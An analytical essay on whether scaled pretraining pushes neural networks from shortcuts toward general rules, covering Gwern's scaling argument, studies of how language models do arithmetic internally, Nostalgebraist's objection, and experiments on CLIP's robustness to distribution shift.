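Gwern pictured a large network as a collection of many sub-models, each a different way of predicting the data. One might hold memorized passages, another might track which words occur together, and a third might carry out a calculation. The network's output blends them all. Sub-models that merely fit accidents of the training data, or overfit, err in different directions and cancel out, which biases the network toward simple solutions.

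Gwern calls neural networks "lazy", meaning that sub-models which memorize pieces of the data, or rely on superficial features, are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. If the model, the dataset or the computing power is too small, training ends with the network using one of these sub-models. It then has a low loss but has missed important parts of the task, as in shortcut learning.

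As training data grows in size and variety, a superficial rule fails on more cases, so its loss ends up higher than a general rule's. A memorized list has to grow with every new case, until it takes up too much of the network. A general rule has neither problem. Gwern pointed to CoinRun, a video game used in research. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

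Gwern's main example is arithmetic. He guessed that a network could memorize tens of thousands of solved additions in the space a general method of adding would occupy, so memorizing is the better choice at first. But GPT-3's training text contains far more arithmetic than that, some of it only implied, and a table covering all of it would be enormous. He wrote that after enough examples there may be a "phase transition", an abrupt switch after which the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums "just is arithmetic". He explained few-shot prompting in the same way. Once a model has met enough different tasks, a general method of picking up a task from its context takes less space than learning every task separately.

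Ilya Sutskever made a similar remark in May 2020 on episode 94 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, where the newest model discussed was GPT-2. Fridman asked whether neural networks could be made to reason. Sutskever said they could and offered AlphaZero as proof, since its network plays Go better than almost any human even without searching ahead. But he said a network trained on a task that doesn't require reasoning is "not going to reason", because it will solve the problem "in the easiest way possible". He called this a well-known effect.

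Sutskever accepted the sceptics' observation and blamed the task. His remark explains why an easy task produces a shortcut, but it does not show that a hard task produces reasoning. A network could also fail at the hard task or find a shortcut that its designers had overlooked.

Later in the interview, he said that a small language model learns spacing, capital letters and common words, then spelling and syntax. He argued that a larger model, once it has learned syntax, can improve its predictions only by learning meaning. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI experiment on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. When the researchers enlarged it from 500 cells to 4,000, one neuron began to track whether the review was positive or negative. Sutskever added that such models showed only partial signs of understanding meaning.

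### What the last fraction of a bit contains

Gwern's fullest account of why text prediction should demand so much of a model traces what the model learns as its loss falls. A model that treats every possible byte as equally likely needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter and space frequencies lowers this to about 5 bits. Learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. Gwern describes these figures as illustrative in a footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. They come from watching small networks that predict one character at a time, whereas GPT-3 predicts longer chunks of text.

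As a language model's predictions improve, the more interesting improvements have very small effects on its loss. Gwern compared "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" with the same sentence using "he". A model that has not learned how names relate to gender gives the two pronouns equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence is 73 characters long, so learning this would reduce the loss by only about 0.014 bits per character. Calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

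Gwern estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that the best models were more than 0.4 bits above that. He argued that the gap must come from everything the models still get wrong, including cause and effect, other people's motives and how an argument develops. He concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

That sentence describes ideal prediction, which no real model reaches. The same figures can therefore support the sceptics. If confusing the living with the dead adds so little to the loss, a shortcut that rarely fails also adds little, so training has little effect on it. The argument also doesn't cover shortcuts that hold throughout ordinary text, as word overlap may, because more text only reinforces them.

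### Gwern's own reasons for doubt

Gwern raised several objections himself. He wrote that the pretraining argument had never convinced him because it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has other methods, such as AIXI (a mathematical definition of a perfect learning agent), that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to run. Text prediction might be another such method. Subtle skills such as logical reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn them. The necessary model might be impossibly large, or the architecture might be unable to represent abstractions at any size. Or the model might spend its training absorbing "more and more literal data and facts" and never get further.

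The last of these restates the shortcut objection. Gwern answered all of them by pointing to GPT-3. He argued that the method would apparently have worked all along, and nobody had been willing to pay for it. GPT-3's success showed that its abilities had grown, but it didn't show that they rested on general rules. Gwern also asked what larger models would learn, and answered that he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

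Gwern did offer a rough extrapolation. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, called this a halving, and asked what a further 30% drop might bring if the last one had brought so much. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, while the formula he used for GPT-3 gives nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. GPT-3's loss was therefore about 2.5 bits per chunk of text, a drop of roughly a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, because the further drop he imagined would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

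### An illustrative calculation

Whether training "forces" a general rule depends on quantities that Gwern left vague. The figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

A trillion characters of training text, roughly the scale of GPT-3's, contain a billion passages of 1,000 characters. If one passage in 10,000 includes a three-digit addition that some shortcut gets wrong, there are 100,000 such sums. If the model gives the right answer to each a probability of about one in a thousand, its loss on each is about 10 bits. The shortcut then adds about a million bits to the loss over the whole corpus, or one millionth of a bit per character.

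The alternative, a full lookup table, needs an entry for every pair of numbers from 100 to 999. Ignoring order, there are 405,450 pairs. The largest sum is 1,998, which takes 11 bits to store, so the table takes about 4.5 million bits. Gwern guesses that the general rule takes as much space as tens of thousands of table entries. If that means 20,000 entries, the rule takes 220,000 bits.

| Method | Bits to store it | Bits lost on the 100,000 sums | Total |
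|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | about 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Full lookup table | 4,460,000 | 0 | 4,460,000 |
| General rule | 220,000 | 0 | 220,000 |

On these figures Gwern is right, because the general rule takes by far the fewest bits. His case is stronger for longer numbers, since each extra digit makes the table about a hundred times longer and hardly changes the rule. But with a tenth of the text, or a shortcut that fails a tenth as often, the shortcut takes only 100,000 bits, which is fewer than the rule.

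An approximate method can also beat exact addition. Suppose a few rough rules narrow each sum down to two equally likely answers. Specifying the right one takes one more bit per sum, or 100,000 bits in all, so the rules beat exact addition if they take fewer than 120,000 bits to describe. Gwern's example compares memorization with arithmetic and omits approximate methods.

The table also includes a penalty for storage, which ordinary training does not impose directly. Training reduces prediction error, and a large network has room to spare. If each weight can hold two bits, the complete lookup table for three-digit addition would fill about 2.2 million weights, or roughly 0.001% of GPT-3, so lack of space would not rule it out.

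A lack of examples might force the model to learn a general solution. The corpus in this calculation contains 100,000 of the sums, fewer than the number of possible pairs. If they were spread evenly, the model would see only about 22% of the pairs in training and would have no stored answer for the rest. But sums in real text are spread very unevenly, because prices, ages and round numbers come up constantly. A model could therefore memorize the common sums, use rough rules for the others, and still predict the text almost as well.

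Gwern allowed for much of this. He wrote that people and networks can learn a separate method for each very common kind of problem, and can do little better than memorize the very rare ones. In his account, a general method helps only with problems that are similar to others, but not too similar. In an appendix he added that general capabilities "need to pay their way" and are not better than the alternatives from the start. The argument then depends on whether a general method is worth learning over the alternatives, which has to be tested for each skill.

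### How much text RoBERTa needed

*The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an experiment of this kind, by Warstadt and colleagues, to support the claim that models pass from superficial correlations to "linguistic biases" as data increases. That study appeared in October 2020, months after the GPT-3 announcement that prompted the essay, so Gwern must have added the citation in a revision. He has revised the essay repeatedly; it cites a 2021 paper for the phase transition, and one editor's note dates from October 2025. The study is better read as a later check on the argument than as one of its original grounds.

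In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished whether a model learns in pretraining to detect a feature of language, such as which verb is the main one, from whether it learns to prefer that feature over a superficial one when both fit the examples. McCoy's team had suspected that BERT could detect such features but had not learned to prefer them.

To measure the preference, they fine-tuned models on examples that two rules explain equally well. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 have neither property. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagree. They built 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features, and gave each trained model a score from −1 (always follows the surface rule) to 1 (always follows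 the linguistic rule).

They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa Base, which they estimated had seen about 30 billion words. When the task was unambiguous, nearly all the models could learn to classify sentences by either kind of feature, so detecting a linguistic feature generally took little pretraining data. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features.

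The preference for the linguistic rule came much later. Every model pretrained on a billion words or fewer clearly preferred the surface rule. Only RoBERTa Base preferred the linguistic rule with any consistency, and it still often followed the surface rule. It did especially well when the surface cue was the word "the", often ignoring that word's perfect correlation with the label. When the cue was capitalization, such as title case, the models strongly preferred the surface rule.

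Warstadt and colleagues also measured how many counterexamples it took to change which rule a model followed. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
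| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa Base) | Already under way at 0% |

On one task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalization, RoBERTa Base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples to adopt the linguistic rule, while models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

This is good evidence for the direction of Gwern's argument. More pretraining made models less likely to adopt the easy rule, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data counted against it. It also fits the later finding by Bandel and colleagues that larger models learned more from the few counterexamples in MultiNLI. But the experiment can't show whether the amount or the variety of text mattered, because RoBERTa Base's text was both more plentiful and more varied, with news and web pages that the others lacked. It also included no models pretrained on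 between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the range where the preference changed.

These features are simple, yet a model that could already detect them needed perhaps a thousand times more data before it tended to use them. Warstadt and colleagues expected NLI to require even more, because it combines grammar with knowledge of meaning and of the world. They thought pretraining on larger datasets was worth continuing, but they also hoped for methods that would teach models more quickly which features matter.

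### What language models do when they add

Gwern's arithmetic example makes a more testable prediction, because researchers can look inside a model and see how it adds. GPT-3's answers alone suggested that it had not learned a fully general method. Brown and colleagues reported that, with demonstrations in the prompt, it solved every two-digit addition in their test, 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. Gwern attributed part of this weakness to the way GPT-3 splits numbers into chunks called tokens, and noted that writing numbers with commas markedly improved its five-digit addition.

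Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", then replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed a lot, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, the components they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the problems. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

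The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to results with a particular remainder, or to two identical operands. For 226 − 68, several rules each add a little weight to 158 and to other numbers, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

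Two further experiments supported the conclusion. When the team switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. When they switched off the neurons for the several rules relevant to a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

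They also checked whether the model changed its method during training. Pythia's developers had published copies of the model from many points in its training, so the team could trace its rules back from the final step, 143,000, to step 23,000. The final rules appeared gradually, and at the intermediate points they accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the model first used a different method that the heuristics later replaced.

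This is evidence against an abrupt switch to arithmetic. But step 23,000 was the earliest point at which Pythia was good at arithmetic, so the study would have missed a sudden change before then. Any such change would still have led to the heuristics, not to the exact method Gwern described.

### An algorithm made of rough rules?

A few months later, a study of nearly the same models reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, analyzed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* by a combination of these quantities:

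a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T works like a clock face with T marks, and the number sets where the hand points. The plain *a* adds a straight line, which stretches the circle into a helix. To add two numbers, the model turns the hand by one amount and then by the other. On the face with 10 marks, the marks are 36 degrees apart. For 47 + 38, the hand turns 252 degrees for the 7 and 288 for the 8, which makes one full circle plus 180 degrees, so it points to 5, the last digit of 85. The face with 100 marks gives the approximate size of the whole sum, and the two together give the answer. Earlier researchers had found this "Clock" algorithm in tiny networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do.

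Kantamneni and Tegmark supported the account by replacing the model's internal representation of a number with the helix they had fitted to it. The model kept most of its ability to add. In GPT-J, they found that some layers bring the two numbers together, the next few build the helix for the sum, and the last ones turn it into an answer. They took this as striking evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms, which would support Gwern's argument.

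They acknowledged that they could not find the exact computation that combines the two helices, and that the Clock might be one method among several. The Clock also explained Llama 3.1 less well than the other two models, even though Llama 3.1 was the best at addition, with 98.0% correct against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 counts as a heuristic in one and as part of a clock face in the other. A rule about ranges and a rule about remainders are both crude, but together they can identify a single number, as the two clock faces do. Gwern's argument may not require the model to add the way schoolchildren do, but it does require a method that works in every case. A model that gets one in five two-digit sums wrong has not reached "just is arithmetic" under either study's description.

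Longer numbers make a better test because they involve carrying. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models, which write an answer from left to right, predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 348 + 253, the first digit of the answer is 5, or 6 if the tens carry. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. Looking one digit ahead reaches only the tens, which isn't enough to determine the first digit. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so the shortcut usually works for two numbers. It fails more often when there are more numbers to add, and the study found that models' accuracy declines accordingly.

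*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a paper on small multiplication models, describes the findings about heuristics as results on large models "whose data never forced a systematic carry". Its own small network did develop an explicit internal record of the carry, but it needed a space before each digit of the answer, which it used to hold the carry. The result supports the core of Gwern's argument, that a network learns the general step when the data leaves no easier way. But this network trained only on multiplication, and broad data may contain very little that forces any particular skill, because each skill is such a small part of it.

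The choice of tokens also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds clock-like number features in many kinds of language model, but a cleanly organized version only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokens and training method. In models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether the clock-like features appeared at all. Nikankin and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own results, because all their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model given separate digits might learn something closer to the school method.

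Heuristics can also be general in the sense that they work across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact set of neurons carried out the arithmetic in all three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. Where a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The repair is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the researchers made it in layers where the answer is already present, so they may have just copied the answer across. The overlap between formats is still informative, because a shortcut tied to the wording of the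 problem, like those that Gururangan's team found in NLI, would not carry over from symbols to word problems.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

Nostalgebraist accepted nearly all of Gwern's reasoning but doubted that it mattered in practice. *larger language models may disappoint you*, drafted in July 2021, appeared that November with a note that its author no longer fully endorsed every claim. The blogger agreed that loss would keep falling, perhaps until only random noise remained, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. Nostalgebraist disagreed about speed, because the abilities people care about might depend on the final reduction in loss, which could be so small that measuring it would take far larger test sets than anyone uses. In that case, the theory could be true and no affordable model would ever benefit.

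Gwern expected faster progress because GPT-3 was visibly smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist doubted it, arguing that most of the leap in language ability came with the smallest of the new models, such as BERT Base and the smallest GPT-2. In this view, scaling them up mainly served to "de-noise" what they could already do, making their strengths more reliable and easier to bring out without adding new ones.

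Much of the post is about measurement. A researcher can test whether a mouse can solve a maze by putting food at the end, but a prompt gives a language model no comparable incentive, because the model was trained to continue text plausibly, mistakes included. A wrong answer may mean that the model can't do the task or that the prompt didn't make the task clear. Larger models are better at working out the task from a prompt, so a rising few-shot score reflects both this improvement and greater ability at the task itself, though readers tend to credit it all to ability. Nostalgebraist preferred to train the model on the task and see how well it could do. GPT-3 looked unimpressive by that standard. Its few-shot scores on most tasks were about level with those of a fine-tuned BERT Large, a model 500 times smaller, so either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had revealed or most of its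 size was wasted.

Supporters of scaling could accept the first possibility, and Gwern did. *The Scaling Hypothesis* repeats his maxim that sampling from a model can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence. He also thought that learning from examples in a prompt was a new ability, which GPT-2 had been too small, or too briefly trained, to acquire. Nostalgebraist answered this too, citing experiments by the blogger Janus in which further examples stopped helping once a prompt described the task clearly enough. This suggests that the examples had mostly served to identify a task the model already knew.

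Nostalgebraist's post does not address the possibility that artifacts in the data account for part of the scores of BERT and other fine-tuned models. Nostalgebraist did consider the objection that fine-tuning might teach new abilities instead of revealing old ones, and replied that adjusting a small subset of the weights works about as well as adjusting them all. That makes it less likely that the model learns a new skill, but a small adjustment could still be enough to make it rely on the word "not".

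Addition gives a cleaner comparison because its answers don't reflect crowd workers' habits. Brown and colleagues reported that the second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and harder problems less than a tenth of the time. The largest version solved nearly all two-digit sums, which fits the idea of de-noising well. The rise from under 10% to 80% on three-digit addition fits it less easily, since the smaller model had evidently recognized what a plus sign means.

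The work on heuristics suggests how both descriptions could apply. Nikankin and colleagues compared problems that Llama 3 8B got right with ones it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics on average, but the heuristics' combined push towards the correct answer was a little weaker. If that holds across sizes, a larger model could begin to solve a class of problems just by having stronger versions of the rules a smaller one already has. It would then score as if it had a new ability while still adding by the same method.

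## OpenAI's CLIP tests the argument on images

In February 2021, OpenAI published a comparison of an image model used zero-shot with the same model fitted to a benchmark's own training data. Neither the GPT-3 paper nor Gwern's essay had made such a comparison. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model, CLIP, which learns from captioned images on the web and can then sort pictures into categories that a user names in words. Sutskever was a co-author.

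### From captions to a classifier

OpenAI collected 400 million images with accompanying text by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 results for each. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. During training, the model is given an image and 32,768 captions and has to pick the caption that belongs to the image. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions.

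To make a classifier, the user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot use because the user supplies no labelled images. An ordinary classifier for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 kinds of object, learns from 1.28 million labelled images.

ImageNet classifiers had matched or beaten people on the benchmark's test set but did much worse on new pictures of the same objects. Radford and colleagues accepted shortcuts as a common explanation, citing Geirhos's team among others, but pointed out that most of the evidence came from models trained on ImageNet. The fault might lie with deep learning, with ImageNet or with the combination. They argued that a zero-shot model "should not be able to exploit spurious correlations" that hold only in one dataset,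 because it has not trained on that dataset. In the blog post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions.

This is the same argument Brown and colleagues made for prompting, with ImageNet in place of the NLI datasets and class names in place of the prompt. Radford's team made the same exception, in a footnote, for correlations found in both the pretraining data and the test data, but they also ran an experiment to test the argument.

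### Effective robustness

Accuracy on new pictures is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, whose pictures come from a different source. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points from the first to the second, compared with 5 for A.

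They found that a model's standard accuracy usually predicted its shifted accuracy closely, so they fitted a baseline to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and measured how far any other model rose above it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Here β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted test expected of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard test. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on the shifted test, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. Then A's effective robustness is 75 − 70 = 5 points, and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

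Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on seven shifted sets. The only technique that helped on several of them was training on more varied data, and on sets of newly collected pictures the gains they listed were only one or two points. CLIP's were far larger. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
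|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by the original procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in unusual places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Pictures that fooled an earlier model | 2.7% | 77.1% |

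CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. The last row exaggerates the difference because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50, a close relative of the ResNet-101, had got wrong. The other rows don't have this problem, and the gains on art, odd angles and sketches are still 35 points or more.

### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

The team then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to the output of its unchanged image network, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

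After CLIP was adapted to ImageNet, its effective robustness dropped to about the level of the best earlier ImageNet models. Most of that drop came from a higher baseline. Adaptation raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, and a model with the higher score should do much better on shifted pictures. The adapted CLIP hardly got worse on them, but its gain barely carried over to any test set except ImageNet's near copy.

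The adaptation experiment came closer to a controlled comparison than any other reply to the shortcut objection. The table above controls only for ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP and the ResNet-101 also differ in design, training data and other respects. The experiment keeps the network and its pretraining fixed and changes only whether the final classifier is built from class names or ImageNet photographs. A classifier fitted to 16 labelled photographs per class was less robust than zero-shot CLIP but matched it on ImageNet, so accuracy is held equal too. However, 16 photographs may be too few to show how varied a class is.

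The experiment does not test fine-tuning the whole network, which researchers had done with BERT. It also does not show what the classifier learned from ImageNet. The classifier might have learned shortcuts, such as using grass to recognize cows, or only the annotators' habits in choosing between overlapping labels. Radford and colleagues asked whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

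Being able to name classes also helps CLIP in a way that has nothing to do with shortcuts. One of the shifted test sets, made from YouTube videos, has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet classifier has to approximate it by combining classes such as "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", while a researcher using CLIP can just write "person". Using that set's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on it by 26.9 points.

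Later work links at least part of the lost robustness to spurious cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show such cues, then compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. By this measure too, training an ImageNet classifier on CLIP's frozen image encoder sharply lowered effective robustness. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that ImageNet classifiers pretrained on much larger datasets, including some based on CLIP, still respond to harmful cues.

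### Data, captions or prompts?

CLIP's robustness could have come from the number of training images, their source, the captions, the use of prompts at test time, or the training method of matching images with captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated these possible causes. Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

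To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another with ordinary class labels. Both followed the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first model from OpenAI's trained text network improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

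They then tried the reverse, keeping a broad collection of images but discarding nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without text. They then turned it into a classifier using 1.7 million of the photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, with that name as the label. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the full collection with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

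Prompts made no real difference either. In more than a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues varied the templates and class names, and sometimes surrounded the name with random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would have done. Models pretrained on ImageNet with other matching-based methods also gained little or nothing. The researchers concluded that the source of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

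That undercuts the claim that prompting itself protects a model. The Flickr classifier had trained on labelled examples of the test classes, just as BERT had trained on labelled NLI examples. It was still about as robust as CLIP, because its examples came from a broader source than ImageNet. Radford's result fits the same explanation, since broad pretraining made CLIP robust and fitting its last layer to narrow data removed most of the benefit. On this evidence, zero-shot use helps because it avoids training on narrow data.

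Fang's models were much weaker than OpenAI's, all scoring below 50% on ImageNet in the main comparisons, and the experiments compared a few image sources without varying diversity directly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports on models trained on different mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the mixture grew more diverse, and CLIP models were only slightly more robust than they were. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP was robust because its training set contained pictures very like the test ones. Researchers removed the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's do, and the retrained models remained far more robust than equally accurate ImageNet models.

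### Shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web

The argument about zero-shot models is close to a truism if taken literally, since a model can't learn a pattern it has never met. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in an appendix, using a purpose-built set of images in nine classes. In training, 80% of each class's images had a background of one particular colour. In the shifted test, each class appeared on other colours. An OpenAI CLIP model used zero-shot scored 73.1% on the original arrangement and 71.2% on the shifted one. After ordinary fine-tuning on the coloured images, it scored 94.8% and 1.3%. Guessing would give about 11%, so the fine-tuned model was relying on the colours. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own training method did little better, at 97.9% and 21.0%.

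But the researchers had invented those colour pairings. Many real shortcuts also hold in web images, where polar bears usually appear on snow. Results on the Waterbirds test, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, suggest that CLIP has learned such patterns. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

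Wang and colleagues searched for these cues in natural photographs. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The finished set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

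That one model's drop proves little, because the researchers chose the pictures to produce it. The better evidence is that other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group, usually by 10 to 24 points. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet generally lost less, the opposite of what Radford's team had found. Wang and colleagues concluded that the older tests had made CLIP look better than it was, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

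They then built a second set by the same procedure, this time using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses from the easy group to the hard group. None of the models in the table was used to choose the pictures.

| Model | Pictures chosen against CLIP | Pictures chosen against an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 19 | 21 |
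| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 14 | 23 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 17 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10 | 18 |
| Large ViT, CLIP | 15 | 14 |
| Large ViT, ImageNet | 11 | 20 |

OpenAI's CLIP models lost about as much accuracy on one set as on the other, while the ImageNet models lost far more on the pictures chosen using an ImageNet model's mistakes. Which type of model looks more robust therefore depends heavily on whose mistakes the test's makers started from. CounterAnimal does not prove that CLIP is less robust in general, nor does ImageNet-A prove that it is more robust.

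CounterAnimal also found that larger models lost less accuracy, which supports advocates who blamed small models. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion web images, the loss fell from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest network. More web data did little by itself. Increasing the number of images from 400 million to two billion reduced the ViT-B/16's loss only from 20.9 points to 20.0, while training it on a more carefully filtered collection of similar size cut the loss to 14.4.

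### How much of the drop is background?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that backgrounds explain CounterAnimal's results. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi hid parts of each picture from a CLIP model to find which regions drove its answer. The model got 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group wrong, but the background drove only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors. Background errors therefore rose from 2.0% of pictures in the easy group to 3.4% in the hard group, about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

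This method probably undercounts errors caused by the background. If an animal's spots could be a jaguar's or a cheetah's, a familiar background may help the model choose correctly. Without that background, the model may choose wrongly while attending only to the animal, and the error is counted as a confusion between species. Removing the background is a better test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that this left the gap almost unchanged for two strong CLIP models, at around 10 and 6 points. For those models, at least, the hard photographs must be harder for some other reason, such as the animal's pose or distance.

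CLIP models still rely on backgrounds, though. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, and one CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. The background accounted for about 16% of its errors, and for roughly twice that share when they also changed the object's size. Large models were more accurate but still made many such errors, so they concluded that scaling alone would not solve the problem.

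Classifying by name also introduces new errors. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than classifiers trained on labelled images, but considerably worse when a class name is ambiguous. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. Labelled examples would show which one the user meant.

### From images to language

CLIP is good evidence that scores gained by fitting a model to a narrow dataset may not carry over to other data, which is one part of the case for prompting. Utama's team later found something similar in language, when fine-tuning RoBERTa raised its score on MultiNLI and lowered it on HANS. Because the two systems are so different, their similar behavior makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of its benchmark.

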